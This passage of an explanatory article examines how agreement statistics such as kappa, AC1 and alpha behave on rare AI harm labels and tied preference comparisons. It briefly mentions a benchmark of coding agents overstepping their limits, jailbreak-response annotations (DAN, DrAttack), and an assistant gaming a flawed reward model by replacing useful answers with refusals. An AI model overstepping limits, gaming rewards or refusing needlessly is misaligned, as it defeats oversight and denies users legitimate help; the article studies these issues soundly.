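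In two other sets, the annotators agreed on every response. The classifier results imply that they called everything in one set safe and everything in the other harmful. Chance agreement is then 1, so the formula for kappa gives zero divided by zero and kappa is undefined. The paper lists kappa as 1.000 for both sets and includes both values in its overall average of 0.786. The average of the remaining seven sets is about 0.72.

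### Kappas of zero and below

Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label and the other doesn't. If rater B calls everything safe, the two agree as often as rater A says "safe", which is also how often they would agree by chance. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI. Two annotators checked samples from each stage of the process and judged most of them correct. In some samples, one annotator chose the dominant label every time, and kappa was 0.000.

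The paper attributes its low kappas to prevalence and treats the high raw agreement as a sign of strong reliability. That conclusion is too strong for the samples in which one annotator never used the rarer label, because we can't tell from those data whether the two annotators would recognise the same errors.

Negative kappas need a different explanation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, compares AI judges with human annotators. Kappa was below zero for some rare kinds of violation, and the paper attributes this mostly to the prevalence paradox. Rarity can push kappa towards zero, but if raters err independently and do better than chance, only sampling error can make it negative. Otherwise, a negative kappa means the raters tend to flag different items. The paper has some evidence of a real problem with the judges, since most disagreements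 involved unusually long logs. The paper's explanation is that the judges lost track of how much computing the agent had used.

### Raters who flag at different rates

The second paradox is that raters who use the labels at different rates can score a higher kappa than raters who use them at similar rates. Gwet and Shankar and Bangdiwala both illustrate it with two pairs of raters who agree on 60 of 100 items:

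| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags 60, B flags 70 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| A flags 60, B flags 30 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

In the second pair, rater A flags twice as many items as rater B, perhaps because A has a stricter idea of harm. This difference raises their kappa, although most people would expect the opposite. Raters with such different flagging rates would often disagree if they labeled items without reading them, so chance agreement is lower and 60% agreement yields a higher kappa. Coefficients that pool the raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, such as Fleiss's kappa, reduce this effect but don't remove it, giving 0.12 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second.

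The result is less strange given how much agreement was possible. In the second pair, A flags 60 items and B flags 30, so they must disagree on at least 30 and their agreement can't exceed 70%. The first pair could have reached 90%. The second pair came much closer to the maximum allowed by how often each rater used the labels. That closeness may be reasonable to measure, but it hides the raters' disagreement about how much harm there is.

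Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that researchers report two numbers alongside kappa to make these effects visible. For 100 items, they are:

prevalence index = (items both flag − items both pass) / 100

bias index = (items only A flags − items only B flags) / 100

The prevalence index is 0 when the raters agree on as many harmful items as safe ones, and close to 1 or −1 when nearly all their agreement is on one label. The bias index is the difference between the two raters' flag rates. Both paradoxes follow from the way these indices determine chance agreement:

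chance agreement = ½ × (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²)

A lopsided sample raises chance agreement and so lowers kappa, while a difference between the raters' flag rates lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. In the table above, the prevalence index shrinks from 0.30 for the first pair to −0.10 for the second, and the bias index grows from −0.10 to 0.30, so both changes raise kappa for the second pair. For the dogs' left eyes, the prevalence index was 0.85 and the bias index 0.08, which gives a chance agreement of 0.86.

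When harm is rare, prevalence usually affects kappa far more than bias does. If one rater flags 2% of responses and another flags 6%, the second is three times as strict, but the bias index has a magnitude of only 0.04, and its square is negligible. Checking that raters use the labels equally often therefore does little to prevent a low kappa. Gwet points out that kappa can be very low even when raters flag responses at identical rates.

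For harmlessness comparisons, both indices should be close to zero. The labels are "first response" and "second response", so if the order is random, raters should choose each about half the time, even if harm is rare. Skew therefore can't explain the low kappa for the comparisons in *BeaverTails*.

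## Do other agreement measures or fixed cut-offs solve the problem?

Other measures give higher scores than kappa when harm is rare, but they give high scores even to raters who can't recognise harm at all. Fixed cut-offs, such as treating 0.8 as reliable, don't solve the problem either, because the same raters can pass or fail depending on how common harm is in the sample. Reporting agreement on harmful responses and agreement on safe responses separately is more informative.

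### How PABAK and AC1 correct for chance

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, who devised the prevalence and bias indices, also proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two categories it is

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

PABAK is the usual kappa formula with chance agreement fixed at 0.5, as if raters who hadn't read an item would be equally likely to pick either category. It is therefore observed agreement on a different scale, and 90% agreement always becomes 0.80. It is also the kappa that the raters would have had if their agreements had been split evenly between the two categories. The kappa of 0.77 that Kowalska and colleagues got by rebalancing the dogs' grades was the PABAK of the original data. PABAK thus depends on the same doubtful assumption, that raters would agree as readily on the rare category as on the common one.

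AC1 keeps the kappa formula but estimates chance agreement differently. If q is the average of the two raters' flag rates, then

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

Gwet reasons that raters are sure about most items and guess only on the rest. He estimates the frequency of guessing as 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Two people who guess between two categories will agree half the time, so the estimated chance agreement is half of that, or 2q(1 − q). AC2 extends the idea to ordered scales and gives partial credit for near misses. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which uses AC2 to check people's ratings of AI conversations, calls Gwet's assumption the "occasional-guessing model".

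Zec and colleagues point out that AC1's chance agreement can't exceed 0.5. As harm becomes rarer, it approaches 0, while Cohen's approaches 1. Justifying the low value requires inferring from lopsided labels that the raters are confident, and that inference is weak. Raters may label nearly every response "safe" because the responses are easy to judge, or out of habit.

### Raters with no skill

Suppose two people each flag 5% of responses at random. They both flag 0.25% of responses and both pass 90.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Their kappa is 0, but their PABAK is 0.81 and their AC1 is about 0.90. If they passed every response without reading any, PABAK and AC1 would both be 1.

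We can run the same test on the skilled raters from the previous section, who catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 95% of safe ones. The last two columns show what random raters would score if they flagged equally often:

| Prevalence of harm | Kappa, skilled | PABAK, skilled | AC1, skilled | PABAK, random | AC1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
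| 1% | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

All three coefficients clearly separate skilled raters from random ones when half the responses are harmful. But when 1% are harmful, AC1 is 0.89 for the skilled raters and 0.88 for the random ones. The skilled raters' AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.89 as harm becomes rarer, although their skill doesn't change, so AC1 depends on prevalence too.

Two raters in Shankar and Bangdiwala never flag the same item, and their kappa is slightly below zero. Yet their PABAK is 0.80 and their AC1 is 0.89, the same AC1 as the skilled raters in the last row of the table. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B-statistic, but it is 0.895 for the raters who never flag the same item, and it would be about 0.90 for the two people who flag 5% at random.

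For harmlessness comparisons, the choice of coefficient makes almost no difference, because chance agreement is close to 0.5 under every formula. Agreement on the *BeaverTails* comparisons is about 0.22 whether measured by kappa, PABAK or AC1.

### Is a low kappa an artefact?

Many researchers regard a low kappa in a skewed sample as a flaw in the statistic. Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, make this case in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), using data on personality disorders. Nine raters, working in pairs, interviewed 67 patients at a hospital in Thailand. For the four pairs in the analysis, agreement on each disorder ranged from 84% to 100%. In four instances, kappa was 0 while AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues argue that kappa miscalculates chance agreement, and that clinicians need a measure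 in line with how often raters actually agree.

In all four instances, however, one rater diagnosed the disorder in a single patient and the other diagnosed it in nobody. One pair saw ten patients, disagreed about whether one had dependent personality disorder, and agreed that the other nine did not. Their AC1 was 0.89, but they never diagnosed the same patient with the disorder, so these interviews can't show that the pair would recognise it.

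Krippendorff makes essentially this objection. He holds that data with almost no variation can't show whether raters can tell the categories apart, however often their labels match. In his 2013 reply, *A dissenting view on so-called paradoxes of reliability coefficients*, he rejects the idea that the coefficients are paradoxical. On his view, a coefficient near zero means that the data don't demonstrate reliability. It doesn't follow that the raters are bad, since they might do well on a sample with enough items of both kinds.

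Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients on a task with known answers. Over 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers varied the difference in length from one pixel to eight, and resampled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 items. The split of answers in a session ranged from even to 99 to 1.

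Zhao and colleagues designed the task so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. Two people who guess should match on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so doubling the number of matching wrong answers gives the agreement due to guessing. They subtracted this from observed agreement and called the result true reliability.

Raw agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation between sessions. AC1 accounted for 72%, and kappa and alpha for only 31%. AC1 was closest to true reliability on average, with a typical error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for raw agreement and 0.32 for kappa. As the split between answers went from 50:50 to 99:1, kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. None of the coefficients takes item difficulty into account, although guessing produced 2% agreement on the easiest items and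 38% on the hardest.

This is good evidence that people don't guess in the way kappa's formula implies, but weaker evidence that AC1 or raw agreement is the right measure for rare harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated true reliability from observed agreement, which favored raw agreement. Their measure also counts every item equally. Suppose two raters are each right 78% of the time, whichever category an item belongs to. Their true reliability would be about 0.56, close to the average in the experiment. If only one item in 100 were harmful, each rater would wrongly flag about 22 of the 99 safe items. A flag from one rater would raise the probability that the other also flagged the item from 23% to just 24%, so a kappa near zero would describe those flags accurately.

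Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that judging the length of bars doesn't represent all rating tasks, and call for replications. For harm labels, Krippendorff's objection seems stronger, because people collect these labels to tell harmful responses from safe ones.

### Meta's ratings of Llama 2

Both problems arise in published harm ratings. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three annotators rate each model response to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. On the five-point scale, 1 and 2 meant a safety violation, while 3 to 5 meant no violation and differed in how helpful the response was. Agreement on the full scale is therefore partly agreement about helpfulness. For Meta's own chat models, the average AC2 was 0.92.

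An AC2 of 0.92 is not enough to show that Meta's annotators could recognise violations, because violations were rare. The 34-billion-parameter chat model and a rival called Falcon both had violation rates of around 4%. Two people who flagged 4% of responses at random would have an AC1 of 0.92. The comparison is loose, because Meta used AC2 and a finer scale. Nothing suggests that its annotators were guessing.

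Across batches, the coefficients ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. They were lower for models that violated the rules more often, such as Vicuna, and higher for models that seldom did. Equally skilled raters could produce this pattern, because their AC1 would fall from 0.89 to 0.73 as prevalence rises from 1% to 50% (see the table above). Vicuna's responses may also have been harder to judge, but the coefficients alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

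### Eight models, two coefficients

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reports more than one agreement coefficient, and the coefficients conflict. Eight models that accept both text and images responded to the same 726 adversarial prompts. Annotators gave the responses 82,256 ratings on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful").

| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 |
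|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 67% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 60% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 46% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

The two Claude models have the highest AC2 values and two of the three lowest alphas. According to the paper, this is because annotators who disagreed about these models and GPT-5 were usually only one point apart. AC2 treats such disagreements as minor, so it stays high.

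This is probably only part of the explanation. An unweighted alpha can't be higher than the share of rating pairs that match exactly. If the table's exact agreement figure is that share, GPT-4o's alpha of 0.936 is possible only if near misses counted as partial agreement.

The two coefficients also treat chance differently, and the no-skill test shows how much this matters. If annotators had rated Claude Sonnet 3.5 at random, in the proportions they actually used, its AC2 would have been between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on how near misses were weighted. Its reported AC2 was 0.964, the highest of any model. Pixtral 12B had the lowest, 0.773, but random ratings would have given it an AC2 of about zero or slightly below. The annotators therefore exceeded chance by far more on Pixtral 12B than on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

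Skew doesn't fully explain the low alphas. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received the lowest rating 81% of the time, yet GPT-4o's alpha was 0.94 and Sonnet 4.5's was 0.36. More of GPT-4o's remaining ratings were at the severe end, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and therefore its alpha. But if annotators had disagreed as little about Sonnet 4.5 as they did about GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5's alpha would still have been about 0.8 or higher. Annotators seem to have had real difficulty agreeing on which of Sonnet 4.5's responses were harmful, which its AC2 of 0.962 doesn't reflect.

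*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the ratings of the first four models, gives another reason for caution. It reports an alpha of 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with 0.280 in the later paper. Van Doren and Ford attribute the low figure to refusals. More than half the disagreements were over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which isn't a disagreement about harm. Refusals can't explain the low alphas for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, because annotators marked fewer than 2% of those models' responses as complete refusals.

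### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient against a fixed scale. The best known comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called kappas up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered the bands to help discuss an example in which neurologists had classified patients with multiple sclerosis. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. They still thought the bands were useful as a guideline.

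Other authors set different cut-offs. Wongpakaran and colleagues list three scales, including one by Joseph Fleiss in which anything under 0.40 is poor. The kappa of 0.32 for Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts is therefore "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Fleiss's. Small samples add to the problem because they widen the confidence interval, which for the two obstetricians' kappa covers four of Landis and Koch's bands.

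Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advises analysts to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. The rule appeared in his 1980 textbook on content analysis and came from a 1969 study of violence on American television that he had worked on. The researchers had adopted it to decide which of their own variables to report, and hadn't derived it from any calculation of how much error would invalidate a conclusion.

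Content analysts still use reliability to decide which variables to keep. Romy, Alcántara and Bedolla (2026), in *A content analysis of the characteristics of the popular mental health podcasts*, had three coders independently classify ten podcasts, and dropped 12 categories for low reliability. They used percentage agreement because most of their categories were highly skewed, and they considered kappa artificially low for skewed categories. Agreement on the categories they kept ranged from 73% to 100%. But not all of these categories were skewed. Coders agreed 73% of the time on whether a podcaster cited sources, and half the podcasters in the full sample did. If the ten podcasts were similarly split, kappa was a little under 0.5, well below Krippendorff's lower cut-off.

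Medical researchers more often use Landis and Koch's bands, and some now apply them to AC1. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, uses the same bands for kappa and AC1, and relies on AC1 and observed agreement where the two coefficients conflict. Viswanathan and Berkman (2011), in *Development of the RTI Item Bank on Risk of Bias*, say AC1 is interpreted similarly to kappa. But a review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warns that the two can't be compared and that the bands are inappropriate for AC1. The no-skill example supports this warning, since two people flagging 5% of responses at random would get an AC1 in the "almost perfect" band.

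Even when researchers apply a cut-off only to kappa, the result can depend on which sample they choose. The skilled raters in the table above have "substantial" agreement when half the responses are harmful and "slight" agreement when 1% are, so a company could pass or fail the same team by choosing which transcripts to give them.

Prevalence doesn't explain the low kappas for harmlessness comparisons. At 0.22 to 0.26, they are far below both of Krippendorff's cut-offs. But he set those cut-offs for analysts who draw conclusions directly from coded data. Training a model on many thousands of labels is a different use, so missing the cut-offs doesn't establish how much a model can learn from those labels.

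### Agreement on harmful and safe responses

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a simpler remedy in 1990, which is to report agreement separately for each category, as Kowalska and colleagues did for the dogs. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare the two figures to sensitivity and specificity. For harm labels they are:

agreement on harmful = 2 × items both flag / (A's flags + B's flags)

agreement on safe = 2 × items both pass / (A's passes + B's passes)

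The raters who flag 5% of responses at random have 5% agreement on harmful responses and 95% on safe ones. If two raters flag at the same rate, their chance agreement on harmful responses equals that rate, so readers can see whether the raters did better than chance. When 1% of responses are harmful, the skilled raters agree on 18% of their flags, compared with 6% for random raters who flag equally often. Agreement on safe responses is about 95% for the skilled raters and 94% for the random ones, so readers can't distinguish the two groups from a single overall figure.

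The *CourtGuard* annotations show the value of measuring agreement separately for harmful and safe responses. Annotators were unanimous more often on the DAN responses than on the DrAttack responses. But for DAN, the published figures imply that pairs of annotators had only about 56% agreement on harmful responses, compared with 97% on safe ones. For DrAttack, agreement was just over 90% in both categories. Someone using the DAN labels to teach a model what to avoid would therefore have much less reason to trust the "harmful" labels than the "safe" ones.

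The two kinds of error also affect the model differently, but a single coefficient merges the disagreement from both. If raters miss harmful responses, the model may learn to produce them, and if they flag safe ones, it may learn to refuse reasonable requests.

Agreement on harmful responses still falls as harm becomes rarer, so researchers can use it to judge how far to trust the flags in a particular dataset, but not to measure the raters' skill. It can also be very imprecise, because at 1% prevalence a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about ten harmful ones. To measure how well raters recognise harm, researchers need a sample with many more harmful responses than ordinary conversations contain.

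## What do ties do to measured agreement?

When two responses are equally harmful, raters who must pick one can only guess, which pulls agreement towards 50%. Such ties are common in harmlessness comparisons. The same judgements can give an agreement rate of 53%, 80% or 86%, depending on how researchers count ties.

### Why near-ties are common

In most harmlessness comparisons, the two responses are either both safe or both unsafe. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators chose between two responses to a prompt, and Meta also collected safety labels for the responses. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and one was safe and the other unsafe in 18%. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the annotator chose the safe response in all of that 18%.

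Two responses with the same label can still differ in how harmful they are. A racial insult and instructions for making a bomb are both unsafe, but most people would consider one worse. People can also prefer one safe response to another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs on which annotators preferred different responses. Both responses were refusals in 20% of the pairs it examined from MultiPref, a dataset of general quality comparisons. The 82% of Meta's pairs with matching labels therefore overestimates how many were true ties.

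Medical comparisons give a more direct count of ties. The rates in *Preferred, Not Safer* imply that clinicians gave both answers the same harmlessness score in about 42% of comparisons, even though they had picked one as better. The scale had only five points, and a finer one would have separated some of these answers. Ties are also common when people judge overall quality, making up 26% of the annotations in MultiPref according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

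Near-ties become more common as models improve. Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, drawing the responses from newer versions of its model over time. The share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. If agreement drops during a project like this, the cause may be better models rather than worse raters.

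### One set of judgements, three agreement rates

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs and may call a tie:

| Judgements | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both see a tie | 78 |
| Both pick the same response | 8 |
| They pick opposite responses | 2 |
| Only one of them sees a tie | 12 |

Researchers could treat "tie" as a third category, drop every pair in which either rater saw a tie, or make both raters choose:

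| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third category | 100 | 86% | 72% | 0.50 |
| Dropped | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Forced choice, ties broken at random | 100 | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |

In the first row, the raters agree on 86 pairs: 78 that both call ties and 8 where they have the same preference. If they split the 12 one-sided ties evenly, each rater calls a tie 84 times and picks each position 8 times, so chance agreement is 0.84² + 0.08² + 0.08², or about 0.72. In the second row, only ten pairs remain, and the raters agree on eight. In the last row, they agree on those eight pairs and, on average, on half of the 90 pairs where at least one of them was guessing.

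The three figures measure different things. The 86% consists mostly of pairs that both raters called a tie. The 80% is how often the raters preferred the same response when both saw a difference, but it comes from only ten pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. It also excludes pairs in which only one rater saw a difference. At least one rater saw a difference in 22 pairs, and the two agreed on the better response in only eight of those. The 53% measures agreement in the labels that a preference model would learn from if the raters had no tie option. If a study published the four counts, readers could calculate all three figures.

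### How ties dilute agreement

A simple formula describes the forced-choice case. If a share t of pairs are true ties, on which raters guess independently, and raters agree at rate a on the rest, then

forced-choice agreement = (1 − t) × a + t/2

Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (1 − t)(2a − 1), where t is the share of pairs that are ties, on which annotators choose at random, and a is the agreement rate on the other pairs. If half the pairs are ties, kappa is half what it would be on the other pairs alone.

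Many combinations of t and a give the same result. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers could have come from any of these:

| Share of true ties | Agreement on the other pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 60% | 82.5% |
| 74% | 100% |

An agreement rate of 63% doesn't show whether people agree about harm when two responses clearly differ, because we can't tell from the rate alone how many pairs were ties. A 60% share of ties is probably too high for Anthropic's data, since the crowdworkers had marked more than the weakest preference on every pair in the dataset. The researchers may still have seen some of those pairs as ties.

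The formula also assumes that raters break ties at random, with equal odds for each response. If both raters pick the response shown first 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of ties. Raters may also break ties using something other than harm. Meta found that mixing 10% helpfulness data into its safety model's training data was especially useful for predicting choices between two safe responses, which suggests that annotators chose partly on helpfulness when both responses were safe. Shared habits like these raise agreement without adding information about harm.

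### Clear and weak preferences

Meta's annotators had to pick a response, but they also said how much better it was. *Llama 2* reports how often Meta's preference models predicted their choices at each level:

| Stated preference | Safety model on safety data | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
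| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The safety model was 64.5% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from near-perfect on the clearest choices to little better than guessing on the weakest. Accuracy varied similarly by safety label, from 94.3% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to 59.9% on pairs with two unsafe responses and 56.9% on pairs with two safe ones. Weighting these figures by how common each kind of pair was gives about 65%, so the low average comes mainly from pairs whose safety labels matched.

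These figures measure how well a model predicts one person's choice, not how often two people agree. Either a limited model or an inconsistent annotator would lower them. Meta reports that its annotators also agreed more often when the responses were more distinct, but gives no rates. The 94.3% for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response is higher partly because Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred the unsafe response.

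### What is lost when weak preferences are dropped

Bai and colleagues had good reason to drop the weakest preferences, because a forced choice between equally harmful responses is close to a coin flip. The practice is common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta's Llama 3 team also discarded pairs of similar responses at one stage of training.

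Filtering by one rater's preferences gives another agreement rate. In the worked example, the first rater sees a tie in 84 pairs, and dropping those leaves 16. The second rater picks the same response in eight of them, the opposite response in two and sees a tie in six. If the second rater has to choose in those six too, the raters will agree on about 11 of the 16, or 69%. Anthropic's 63% is a figure of this kind, since the filter used the crowdworkers' preferences and not the researchers'. It can't be compared directly with agreement in a dataset that kept every pair.

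The filter also discards pairs in which another rater would have seen a difference. In the example, the second rater had a preference in six of the 84 dropped pairs. Some near-ties still get through. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples from Anthropic's published data, using scores from ten preference models that other researchers had trained on it. In one example, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.003.

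Training only on clear preferences gives a model no examples of two responses that deserve the same score. Chen and colleagues tested the effect in machine translation using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate preference model. Their "tied" pairs were translations with nearly identical scores on an automatic quality measure. In one setting, a model trained only on clear preferences correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties. It gave most ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1, which means it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations.

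Comparisons also leave out how harmful a pair is, whether or not researchers keep the ties. A tie can be between two dangerous responses or two harmless ones. Meta addressed this by adding a term to the safety model's training that used the safe and unsafe labels directly. The share of unsafe responses that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. Accuracy on comparisons can therefore change little even when a model gets much better at recognising harm.

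Another option is to keep weak preferences but give them less influence. Meta trained its preference models to put a wider gap between two responses' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger. In a test on helpfulness data, the larger of two such margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and barely changed it on the weakest, from 54.5% to 54.3%. It also pushed the model's scores towards the extremes, which Meta thought could cause problems in reinforcement learning.

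### Partial credit for ties

Weighted kappa can give partial credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a response. If that counts as half a disagreement, the raters in the worked example have a weighted agreement of 92%. But chance agreement also rises, to 85%, so weighted kappa is 0.46, slightly below the unweighted 0.50. Quadratic weighting, which counts it as a quarter of a disagreement, gives a kappa of 0.38.

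Partial credit lowers kappa here because weighting emphasizes opposite picks more. The raters made opposite picks in 2% of pairs, but random answers with the same frequencies would have produced them in only 1.3%. The raters were better at spotting which pairs contained a difference than at agreeing on its direction, and quadratic weighting is the most sensitive to direction.

Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.27 for quality comparisons in MultiPref, where annotators could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. They report 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and the difference between the scores served as the preference. Neither figure is comparable with the unweighted kappas of 0.22 to 0.26 for forced choices in the *BeaverTails* and Anthropic data.

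Researchers also give half credit when they rank models. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, has counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). In training, researchers can do the same by labeling the pair 0.5, which trains the model to score both answers equally. On average this has the same effect as breaking ties at random, but without the extra noise.

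### Statistical models of ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties, since the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add to 1. Statisticians have extended it to include ties in two main ways. Here, d is the score gap R(A) − R(B).

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that judges can't perceive very small differences and call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold:

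P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. A larger θ means a higher threshold.

Davidson's model of 1970 instead keeps the ratio between the two preference probabilities the same as in Bradley–Terry. The probability of a tie is proportional to their geometric mean:

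P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2νe^(−d/2) × P(A preferred)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Suitable values differ from one application to another (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). In both models, ties become less likely as the gap between the responses grows.

The two models have different implications for datasets without ties. Suppose that A truly leads B by one point, and that two responses with equal scores would tie half the time (θ = 3 and ν = 1, the values Chen and colleagues used):

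| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| B preferred | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap learned if researchers drop ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Gap learned if raters break ties at random | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties does not distort the estimated gap between two responses under Davidson's model, because the model separates the chance of a tie from the chance that each response wins when there is no tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Rao and Kupper's model does not allow this separation. Under their model, the pairs that exceed the threshold for a tie favour the better response more strongly than the true gap would suggest, so a preference model trained on those pairs exaggerates the gap.

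Forced choice has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues prove that, if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model and guess on ties, a Bradley–Terry model will underestimate every gap, even with unlimited data. The shortfall is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). When θ is 3, this limit is 0.51 points, and forced choice removes about a tenth of a five-point gap and nearly a quarter of a one-point gap. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, forced choice halves gaps of every size.

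None of this changes which response scores higher. If every rater compared every pair equally often, Davidson's model would rank the responses in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). But the size of the gaps between scores matters in reinforcement learning, because training balances a higher score against a penalty for drifting from the assistant's starting point. If the gaps are too small, training will do less to steer the assistant away from harm unless developers adjust the penalty. Researchers can check which model of ties fits their raters only if they have recorded the ties.

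### Training on tie labels

When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to standard DPO and marked the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, performance fell on both translation and summarisation. When they instead marked the pairs as ties and replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, the model performed about as well as one trained on clear preferences alone and stayed closer to its starting point. It also recognised ties much better. With Rao and Kupper's formula, it correctly classified 72% of new ties, compared with 33% for the model trained only on clear preferences, though its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 75% compared with 87%.

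Gains in predicting preferences have been less consistent. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, trained a language model with a formula like Rao and Kupper's on two datasets. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% when ties made up 17% of the training data. On UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4% when ties made up 20%. Including ties lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy by about one percentage point on both datasets. Liu and colleagues found that a tie-aware model beat the standard one, but AI models had labelled the ties in their data, and the researchers name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

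The choice between dropping ties and giving them half credit may matter less. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two for models that predict what will happen next in simple games, and found small differences whose direction varied by game.

Tie labels also help to stop a preference model from predicting a clear winner where annotators see none. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority choices in MultiPref. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Training on every individual annotation lowered these averages to 58% and 67%. Some excess over 50% is unavoidable because the calculation always uses the higher-scored response. In video generation, *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that standard training often leaves sizeable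 score gaps between tied videos, and that a loss based on Rao and Kupper's model reduces these gaps towards zero.

When a reward model scores equally good responses differently, an assistant trained with it can raise its reward without improving. *SoliReward* (2025), also on video, tries to prevent this by pairing good videos with each other and penalising any gap in their scores. The equivalent for harmlessness would be to treat two safe responses as a tie, so that an assistant would gain nothing by replacing a safe and useful answer with a refusal. Pairs of unsafe responses are less suited to this, because one is often much worse than the other. The results from video and translation may not carry over to harm labels, but both responses were safe in 47% of Meta's safety pairs, so there would probably be plenty of data to test this on.

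### When a tie is the wrong answer

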